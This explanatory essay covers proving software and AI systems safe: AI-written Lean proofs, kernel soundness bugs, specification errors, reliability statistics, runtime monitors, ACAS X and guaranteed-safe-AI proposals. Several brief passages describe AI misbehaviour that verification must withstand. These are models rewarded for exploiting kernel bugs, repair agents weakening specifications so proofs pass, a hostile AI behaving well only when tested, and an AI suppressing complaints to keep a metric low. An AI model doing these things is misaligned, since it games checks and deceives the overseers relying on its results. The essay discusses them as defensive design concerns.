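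Anthropic used Claude to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995 in a 129-page paper. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* says the Lean version has 13 million lines and is more than five times as large as Mathlib, the library Lean's users have built over years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says the agents took just under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens (word fragments). At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost about $150,000. This is cheap for a project that Anthropic expected to take several years, but few companies would spend that much to prove one property of an ordinary program.

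The largest case is the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, after about six weeks of work with Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified it and expressed "full confidence" that it was correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

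To do so, they had to check more than whether Lean accepted the files. They compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, in case he had proved something easier. They exported the proof as plain data and ran several independent checkers on it, so that no code in the original files could interfere. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, with no added unproved assumptions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that his check included a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

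In December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the Riemann Hypothesis. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told reporters no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge says the same of himself. This is a loss for mathematicians, who want to know why a theorem is true. An engineer who wants to know whether a pump can exceed its limit could accept an unreadable proof, provided that the checker is sound and the theorem states the property the engineer needs.

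### Errors in the kernel

The soundness of the checker became a practical concern in July 2026, when Lean's developers fixed two errors that allowed its kernel to accept invalid proofs. Either error let a user prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement.

Patrick Hulin found the first error with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes for version 4.32.1 of Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already cheat in simpler ways. The developers recommend a separate tool, comparator, for proofs from untrusted sources, and this error did not affect it.

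The second error was more serious because comparator did not protect against it. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers posted a fix within an hour.

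An independent checker called nanoda did not have this error, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Nanoda's developer had only just fixed that second error, so the Lean team advised users who might receive malicious proofs to update both programs. A later release fixed further kernel errors, and the Lean team acknowledges that in one of those cases nanoda had accepted the same false proof.

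Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that cross-checking works because a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is a good reason to use several kernels, but the shared error shows that the protection is limited. If two kernels each accept a particular false proof with probability 1 in 1,000, both accept it with probability 1 in a million only if their errors are independent. Programmers who implement the same complicated rules can easily make the same mistake.

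Kernel errors mattered less when people wrote the proofs, because an honest mathematician is unlikely to exploit one by accident. But if developers reward an AI model each time the kernel accepts its proof, they reward it for finding kernel errors as well as genuine proofs. Engineers can rely on the proofs without trusting the model only if the kernel can withstand an attack, which is a stricter requirement than catching honest mistakes.

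Lean's developers have responded by promising to invest in more testing and more independent kernels. Two of the checkers that the Lean and Mathlib communities ran on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs need a checker too, but an error would now have to get past both checkers. Recovering from a kernel error is also fairly easy, because engineers can rerun their old proofs through the corrected kernel and need to worry only about those that fail.

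### Specifications become the hard part

A kernel can reject a bad proof but not a bad specification. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts patients' weights from lowest to highest. A specification that requires the opposite order is wrong. One that requires only that the output be in ascending order is too weak, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. One that applies only to lists with fewer than zero entries is vacuous, because no such list exists, so every program satisfies it.

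Clark Barrett, one of the researchers behind Reluplex, now helps to run &Truth, a start-up that wants to use AI to verify the world's software. "It is possible to do something that was not possible before," he told the New York Times. But in the same article, *Cyber Defence*, Metz points out that somebody must first write down how an application should behave, and that software is much messier than mathematics. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before Claude began work on it, whereas most programs have no comparable specification.

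An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of how much finding bugs depends on knowing which rule the code should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes the experiment, which used 21 known logic errors in four libraries, including the database SQLite. A logic error makes a program break a rule it should follow, often by returning a wrong result without crashing, so proofs that a program never crashes would miss many such errors. In one method, Claude Mythos 5 tried to argue informally that the code was correct, which should fail where the code is wrong. It found all 21 errors when the researchers told it the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. In a second method, the model simply reviewed the code as an agent and found 20 errors with the rule and 11 without.

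Newer models are better at inferring the rules. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one error and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of this gain may come from memory, because the later models could recall most of the bugs made public by the end of 2024. On the nine errors that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five. Memory therefore doesn't explain the whole gain, but even the best model missed four of these errors.

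*Agentic Proving for Program Verification* measures the quality of AI-written specifications more directly. Claude Code wrote Lean specifications for CLEVER, a set of short programming problems, and 98.8% were "arguably valid". CLEVER also has a stricter test, in which a specification must be proved equivalent to a reference version. On the part of the benchmark that was itself correct, 81.3% passed. The failures overstate the error rate, because a sound specification might fail if it describes the task differently or if Claude could not prove the equivalence. But the 1.2% not counted as arguably valid may understate it, since that label is a matter of judgement. Part of the benchmark had to be set aside because it contained errors, so AI is not the only source of faulty specifications.

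Even a 1.2% error rate adds up over many specifications, just as it does over many answers from a learned predictor. If a program has 100 parts, each with its own specification, and the errors are independent, the chance that all the specifications are right is only about 30%. The kernel prevents this problem for proofs, but not for specifications that a model writes and nobody checks.

Engineers can check a specification by breaking the program on purpose, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet, and seeing whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification is too weak to exclude that fault. They can also have two specifications written separately and try to prove them equivalent. An AI system can do much of this work, but if both specifications rest on the same misunderstanding of what the hospital wants, they will match and still be wrong.

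Writing a specification can also reveal errors before any code exists. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, wanted to show that accounts would always be able to pay their transaction fees. It started with only a written description of the rules. The company's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* recounts that within a few weeks its engineers found a mistake in the design while trying to prove this property of a model in Rocq. The proof covered only the model, so they later proved that the C++ function that carries out these checks is equivalent to the model.

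Without that last step, a proof about a design may not apply to the program. Anthropic's FlashProve is a prototype that lets a user check cryptographically which language model produced a reply. Its developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but they warn that they can't promise the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code by hand.

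### Keeping proofs up to date

Ordinary software changes every week, and a proof about last week's version does not cover this week's. Updating the proof can take much longer than changing the code, as it did for seL4. A proof about compiled code can stop applying even if the source code stays the same, because a new version of the compiler may produce different instructions.

A proof can also stop working when the program has not changed. The tools for SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, search for much of a proof automatically, and newer versions search differently. Quentin Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells these tools. His *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026) describes code for moving data in memory that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer complete the proof. He knew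 how to repair the proof but put it off for years because it would have taken several days.

He eventually gave the job to an AI agent, along with the code and his original explanation of the proof. He considers this particularly effective because SPARK code already contains its specification and many of the reasons why it holds. His company has an interest in that conclusion, and one example is weak evidence. Still, language models are well suited to repairing an existing proof, because the specification is settled and the prover can reject a bad repair. Claude's new proofs for the libraries it had corrected are further evidence of this. РБК-Украина reports that Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to lower the cost of verifying critical components considerably, which implies that the cost is not yet negligible.

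When a code change breaks a proof, an agent doing automatic repair can fix the proof, fix the code or weaken the specification until the old argument works again. The kernel accepts the result in all three cases, so a weakened specification can go unnoticed. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the specification in a file that the agent cannot edit and comparing every new theorem with it, as the Lean community did for the Riemann Hypothesis. But if the hospital changes what it wants the pump to do, the specification has to change too, and someone who understands both the pump and the formal language has to approve the new one.

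## What can be guaranteed when a safety-critical system has a learned part?

Language models can now write proofs about ordinary programs, but they cannot prove that a neural network recognises every pedestrian in a car's camera images, because nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a pedestrian. Engineers who put such a network in a car, an aircraft or an infusion pump must instead seek assurance by testing the finished system for a long time and counting the failures, or by designing it so that its safety depends as little as possible on the network being right.

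### How long would the tests have to run?

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in any given hour, independently of every other hour. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

which is 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So after $n$ hours without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most $3/n$. If $p$ were any higher, such a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance.

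Testing a system to show that it fails no more than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of running without a failure. That is 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand machines.

The rate most often quoted for catastrophic failures in civil airliners is one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

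Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion and then looked for ways around it. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. They did this for six programs from an earlier experiment, generously assuming that the trend would continue to the target. The last bug that had to be fixed would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

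Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team to handle. Neural networks trained on the same examples are likely to share weaknesses too.

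Testing cannot confirm that the versions fail independently either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the average time between joint failures by a factor of 1,000.

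Littlewood and Strigini also show that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system, and then sees it run for $t$ hours without failure, should give it only a 50% chance of surviving another $t$ hours. This argument applies equally to conventional software, but conventional software comes with other evidence, such as design reviews and proofs, most of which has no equivalent for a trained network.

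### Adding other evidence to the tests

Not everyone thinks the problem is hopeless. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Many reliability targets are also far less strict than one in a billion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how much other evidence can help. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the $3/n$ rule, developers of a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a death to claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Suppose that before any road tests, they have good reason to be 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues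 assign the other 10% in whatever way makes the conclusion weakest. Here, that means assigning it to the possibility that the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because miles without a death do the least to rule that out.

The calculation is easiest in odds. The developers start at 9 to 1 in favour of the safer car, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. If $p$ is the human death rate per mile and $\epsilon$ is a hundredth of it, then $n$ clean miles multiply the odds by

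$$e^{(p-\epsilon)n}.$$

Developers who start with 90% confidence must multiply their odds by 19/9, or about 2.1, to reach 95% confidence, which takes 69 million miles. Those who start with only 10% confidence need a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, more than the simple rule requires.

So the conclusion depends heavily on the prior confidence, which the developers have to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for this kind of argument. If a method has succeeded in all of $n$ past projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row, and each system must have run long enough to count as a success.

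Test miles also support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that drove them, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). This is a problem for developers who regularly retrain their networks. Zhao and colleagues calculate how the miles needed depend on the developers' confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. If the developers are certain, the 69 million miles carry over in full. At 99% confidence they need about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million more. The last figure exceeds what the first version needed, because the developers no longer have direct grounds for thinking that the car on the road is a hundred times safer than a human.

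Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax another assumption by allowing one failure to change the chance of the next, as might happen when a car drives the same foggy road twice. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on releasing vehicles in stages, which limits the harm they can do while there is still little evidence about them.

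Doubt about premises also limits what engineers can claim from a proof, such as one about the pump's dose limit. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the observation that nobody can state a safety claim about software with complete certainty. An engineer who is 99.9% sure of a proof's assumptions, but doesn't know what happens if they are false, can claim a failure probability no lower than about one in a thousand, which is far above one in a billion.

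In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they thought no such problems existed yet. A component that only decides when a car must brake is a good candidate.

### A monitor with a safe fallback

The Simplex architecture lets engineers prove some properties of a whole system even when its main controller is unproved. This complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes actions. A runtime monitor allows an action if a much simpler fallback controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. Otherwise, the monitor hands control to the fallback.

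Take a car that is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes reduce its speed by 5 m/s every second. The network wants to accelerate at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. Once the monitor allows the acceleration, it cannot intervene until the next check. In that time the car covers

$$20 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 2.01 \text{ m}$$

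and reaches 20.2 m/s. To stop from there it needs

$$\frac{20.2^2}{2 \times 5} = 40.804 \text{ m}.$$

The monitor may therefore allow the acceleration only if at least 42.814 m of road is free, or about 42.8 m. (In the software, engineers should round up. A limit of exactly 42.8 would be 1.4 cm short.) For speed $v$, acceleration $a$, braking $b$ and checking interval $T$, the condition on the free distance $d$ is

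$$d \;\ge\; vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

The proof that the car never hits the obstacle uses the invariant $d \ge v^2/(2b)$, which means that the car can still stop in time. If the invariant holds at one check and the monitor allows the acceleration, the condition above ensures that it still holds at the next check. If the monitor brakes instead, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the invariant holds throughout. Because the invariant always holds, the car stops before the obstacle.

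This proof assumes nothing about the network except the limit on its acceleration. The proof still holds if the network has billions of parameters, is retrained every night, or is even malicious, as long as its commands can't bypass that limit on their way to the wheels. Proving this one property therefore doesn't require solving the problems that make large networks hard to verify.

The proof does rely on the fallback working. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture* notes that verifying the fallback is usually the hardest part, so developers commonly assume it works and lose every guarantee the architecture was meant to provide. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 4 m/s². At 20.2 m/s, it would then need 51 m to stop, but the monitor would have let it get within 40.8 m.

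### When perception is wrong

The monitor also needs the free distance, which in many cars a learned network estimates from camera images. Suppose the obstacle is 41 m away but the network estimates 50 m, and it keeps overestimating the distance by the same proportion, about 22%.

With the true distance, the monitor would have braked at once and the car would have stopped a metre short of the obstacle. With the false distance, it allows the acceleration at this check and the next two, then brakes at the fourth, when the car is doing 20.6 m/s and the obstacle is 34.9 m away. The car hits the obstacle at 8.7 m/s (about 31 km/h). The monitor has worked as specified and its proof is still correct, but one of the proof's premises is false.

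This is the same problem the infusion pump had with pounds and kilograms. The camera's report is consistent with the monitor's theory, and together they imply that the road is clear. A second sensor that measures distance differently, such as radar, could reveal a conflict, provided that the monitor compares the two distances and uses the shorter one.

Engineers can also build in a margin. If they know that the network never overstates distances by more than 10%, the monitor can divide each reported distance by 1.1, and then require a report of at least 47.1 m before the car may accelerate. But they would have to establish the 10% limit for every scene the car might meet, including those in which the network misses the obstacle and reports no distance. Since they cannot prove this for camera images, they have to rely on tests, and showing an error rate of one in a billion hours again takes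 3 billion hours of testing.

The monitor reduces what the tests must cover from everything the network might do with the steering, brakes and accelerator to how often it overstates a distance. Engineers can check this by comparing the network's estimates with distances measured by tape. Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest that simple safety subsystems of this kind could justify confidence in a car before its road tests.

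Similar monitors can work for machines that move in more complicated ways. Engineers often use a control barrier function, a quantity that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe, and limit how fast it may fall as it approaches zero. For the car, $d - v^2/(2b)$ would work. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) is about using such functions on an F-16 fighter jet. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre that remains safe. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues describe a controller that switches between stored sequences of actions, and prove that it stays safe indefinitely if the model's assumptions hold.

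### ACAS X

The most thorough attempt to prove something about an industrial system that nobody programmed by hand concerns ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed for airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, to descend or to avoid one of these. It bases this advice on a very large table of scores, which an optimisation program computed from a model of how aircraft are likely to move, balancing the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alarms. Although the table is not a neural network, it poses the same difficulty because no engineer wrote the rules it follows. Developers did train neural networks to replace the table in ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft.

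Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the table indirectly. For each piece of advice, they first worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice can never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. The regions are formulas, so they hold for any table. They then proved the regions correct in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and compared them with the advice in the table.

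The proof assumes that ACAS X measures both aircraft perfectly, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot follows the advice within a set delay and with a minimum acceleration.

The comparison covered all 648.6 billion points in the table. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, 15.2 billion of them (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advice was not provably safe but other advice would have been. The remaining 97.7% includes points from which no advice was provably safe, for instance when two aircraft are already too close to avoid each other, so it is not a pass rate.

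In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher, 4,000 feet ahead and descending at the same rate. If both continue, they reach the same altitude after 12 seconds and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when one passes over the other 10 seconds later. But the table advises the pilot not to climb. She levels off about 155 feet higher, the other aircraft keeps descending, and they pass with only 67 feet between them vertically. The developers traced the fault largely to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and began to improve that part of the system.

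Not every counterexample is dangerous. The 2015 model assumes that the pilot may follow the same advice forever, whereas ACAS X can issue new advice every second and often corrects itself. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore added regions in which the first advice need not stay safe forever, as long as later advice can still prevent a collision. They call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the points of the table, and good advice at every corner of a cell does not guarantee good advice in the middle.

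Both papers assume that the other pilot does nothing. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, drop this assumption and treat the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may turn, climb or descend within limits, even in the worst possible way. They prove that a pilot who starts in a safe region always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, provided that the other aircraft is not too agile. This does not prove that the ACAS X table recommends that manoeuvre.

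The safe regions could also serve as a runtime monitor. Jeannin and colleagues proposed that ACAS X check its final advice against the regions during flight and replace it if necessary, which would also cover the interpolated advice. They were still discussing this with the developers at the time. Because the regions do not depend on the table, the proof does not have to be redone when the table changes. Later researchers have reused the theorem. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) transfers it from the formula that is easiest to prove to one that is easier to compute.

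None of this would have prevented the 2002 collision over Überlingen between two airliners equipped with the older system, TCAS. As Jeannin and colleagues recount, TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. A proof that assumes the pilot follows the system does not apply when the pilot obeys air traffic control instead.

### Checking a language model's answers against rules

A program can check a chatbot's answer and withhold it if necessary. Amazon sells a feature called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a language model's answers with an organisation's written rules. A customer uploads a document, such as a hospital's policy on infusion rates, and language models translate it into variables and logical rules, which people can read and correct before use. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into the same variables.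 A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then checks the answer against the rules.

Let $\Gamma$ be the rules and the facts in the question, and let $C$ be the claim in the answer. If $\Gamma$ proves $C$, the answer is valid. If $\Gamma$ proves $\neg C$, it is invalid. If $\Gamma$ proves neither, the answer may be true but does not follow from $\Gamma$. Suppose the policy limits the rate to 0.1 mL per hour for each kilogram of body weight. A nurse asks whether she may set 7 mL per hour for a 60 kg patient, and the chatbot says yes. The solver derives a limit of 6 mL per hour, so the answer is invalid. If the nurse had not given the patient's weight, the solver could prove neither "yes" nor "no". If the facts contradict the rules, $\Gamma$ proves every claim, so Amazon's feature reports that case separately.

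This kind of checking can provide the coherence across domains that training does not. If a chatbot gives only answers that the solver has proved from one fixed, consistent set of rules and facts, its answer about a drug cannot contradict its answer about the patient. But the chatbot then cannot answer any question that those rules and facts do not settle, which includes most of what people ask chatbots.

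The guarantee covers only the steps after the translation. If the nurse types "the patient weighs 132", meaning pounds, and the language model records 132 kilograms, the solver will correctly prove from that weight that 13 mL per hour is within the limit. A mistake in translating the policy is easier to catch because people can review that translation once, whereas nobody reviews the translation of each question. Amazon addresses this by generating several translations and reporting an ambiguity when they disagree, but the translators can share a misunderstanding, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

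Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99% for the check. The company measured this itself, and "up to" makes 99% a maximum. The figure's significance also depends on how accuracy is defined. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. If the check approves 1% of wrong answers, it will let one through for every 2,000 answers on average. If instead 1% of all its verdicts are mistaken, it will make ten mistakes per 1,000 answers, and all ten could be approvals of wrong answers. A hospital would have to measure the error rate on its own policy and nurses' questions, because accuracy can vary a great deal between tasks.

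### What the rules require

Regulators do not generally demand proof. The main standard for software in civil aircraft, DO-178C, grades software by how serious its failure would be. For the most critical grade, it requires developers to trace every piece of code to a requirement, review it and test it. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "sound the alarm if the rate is too high or the syringe is empty", three tests are enough: one with neither condition true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

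Code coverage provides almost no information about how a neural network behaves. The network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, so a few inputs can exercise all of it, even if the network has billions of parameters. The behaviour depends on those parameters, and engineers cannot trace any individual parameter to a requirement.

A supplement, DO-333, lets developers use formal proof in place of some of the reviews and tests, but does not require it. Those who use it must show that the method is sound and its assumptions are justified, and they must still run some tests on the actual hardware.

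DO-178C does not require 3 billion hours of testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard's explanation for giving no guidance on predicting reliability from development data: the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The airliner target of one in a billion excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini consider this exemption unreasonable when engineers quantify every other risk. IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, does recommend statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, though it states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

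In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gave guidance for machine learning systems that assist human operators or work alongside them. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, estimate how well the network will perform on new cases, and test its robustness. Formal methods are one way to support such claims. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed rules on trustworthy AI.

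All this amounts to making a case supported by evidence, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) had recommended for software in general. The report called for developers to state exactly which properties they claim for a system, and under which conditions, because no system is dependable in every respect.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it classes AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, as high-risk, but leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. They will also have to test their systems against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. The maker of a pump with a learned dose predictor would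 have to choose an acceptable error rate, justify it and show that the predictor meets it. The Act would not require a proof that the pump stays below its limit, although that is the part that is easy to prove.

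## Could a general AI system be proved safe?

It is easy to prove that the infusion pump stays below its dose limit, because the limit is a formula and every rate passes through one step that enforces it. But a general AI system might write software, order chemicals and advise patients, and nobody has a complete list of what it must never do. Some researchers still think that such a system could be proved safe, and that nobody should run one without that proof.

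### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use proofs from an AI that may be hostile, and rely on a sound checker to reject invalid ones. The AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker, and people control the specification.

Each program would carry its own proof, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, and hardware would check the proof before doing anything. Suppose a terrorist group wants an AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. The design program would not produce anything it could not prove safe for humans. If the group used another program, the data centre's processors would not run it without a proof. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would also require proofs. These devices would have to resist tampering too, for example by erasing their cryptographic keys when a sensor detects an attack.

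Tegmark and Omohundro agree that large neural networks are too messy for such proofs, so they expect the deployed system to be ordinary code. They argue that networks are powerful because they are good at learning, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, conventional software could run it just as efficiently. An AI would either write this software or take a trained network apart and reconstruct its algorithm. This is the least developed part of the proposal, since interpretability research has so far produced proofs only about tiny transformers. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an AI may need general intelligence before it can turn all its knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late.

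### Does a missing proof mean that there is a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem (not the incompleteness theorem), which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have only finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find.

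If a single computer with no outside input is safe, a list of every state it can reach would prove it, because none of those states would be unsafe. So if no proof exists, the computer can reach an unsafe state. But engineers usually know only that they have not found a proof. For a computer with 1,000 bits of memory, the list could have about $10^{301}$ entries, so a safe computer may have no proof short enough to write down.

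The argument is weaker for a system that acts on the world. If the axioms do not imply that the system is safe, they allow some possible world in which it does harm, but that may not be the actual world. A theory that omits the patient's weight cannot prove that 6 mL per hour is safe, even if that rate is safe for the actual patient, who weighs 60 kg.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue more convincingly that, without a proof, people must judge a system by its behavior, which a hostile AI can manipulate, for instance by behaving well whenever it detects a test. A sound proof checker prevents such deception. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it does not show that anyone can produce them.

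### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a broader family of approaches. A guaranteed safe system needs three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how reliably the AI, which can remain a black box, meets the specification in the world model.

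The guarantee can be a bound on a probability. If $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of world models and $P_M$ is the probability according to model $M$, it might read

$$\forall M \in \mathcal{M}:\; P_M(\text{harm}) \le \delta.$$

For example, suppose an AI proposes giving a patient 6 mg of a drug per hour for ten hours. In a simple model of the body, the drug's concentration in the blood rises towards the hourly dose divided by the patient's clearance, which is the volume of blood the body clears of the drug each hour. Nobody has measured this patient's clearance, but the doctors are sure it lies between 2 and 4 litres per hour. The concentration therefore never exceeds 6/2 = 3 mg per litre. If harm begins at 4 mg per litre, the dose is safe for every clearance in the range. The only other danger in the model is a stuck valve, with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 in any hour. By the union bound,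 the probability of harm over ten hours is at most 1 in 10,000.

In the model, the valve has a known maximum probability of failure, but the clearance has only a range, so the verifier has to assume the worst value in it. Economists call uncertainty like that about the clearance Knightian uncertainty. The world model doesn't need to be exact, as long as the true value lies within the range. If the patient's liver is failing and the clearance is really 1 litre per hour, which is outside the range, the concentration rises towards 6 mg per litre and the guarantee fails for the patient, even though it still holds for the model.

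Dalrymple and colleagues propose that doubts about the world model should weaken the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, whatever happened at earlier steps. A plan of $n$ steps that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, this guarantee is about 90% for 1,000 steps but less than 0.005% for 100,000. The longer plan may still be safe, but the guarantee is almost useless. A 99.99% guarantee over 100,000 steps would require an $\epsilon$ of about one in a billion. By the $3/n$ rule, establishing that by observation alone would take about 3 billion steps without an error.

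### Grades of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of their levels.

| Component | Low | Intermediate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
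| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven bound, with a proof that people can read |

They consider a verifier strong enough only if it reaches level 8 or above. Level 8 requires a formula for how much of the system's behaviour the search has not yet covered. Level 9 requires a proven upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure.

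By these standards, the theorem that lean-zip restores the original data after compression needs no world model, because it concerns only the program's input and output. Its specification is at about level 3 and its proof at level 9. For a general AI, the levels of the components can differ widely. A perfect verifier combined with a learned simulator would prove what happens in the simulator, which may differ from what happens in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues allow engineers to combine precise models of sensors with looser models of people, but a guarantee that depends on both is only as reliable as the looser one.

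Writing the specification is harder still. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens after people follow the advice. They could instead require that it never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure, such as the number of complaints, may track harm in normal use, but a capable AI that has to keep that number low may do so by discouraging complaints.

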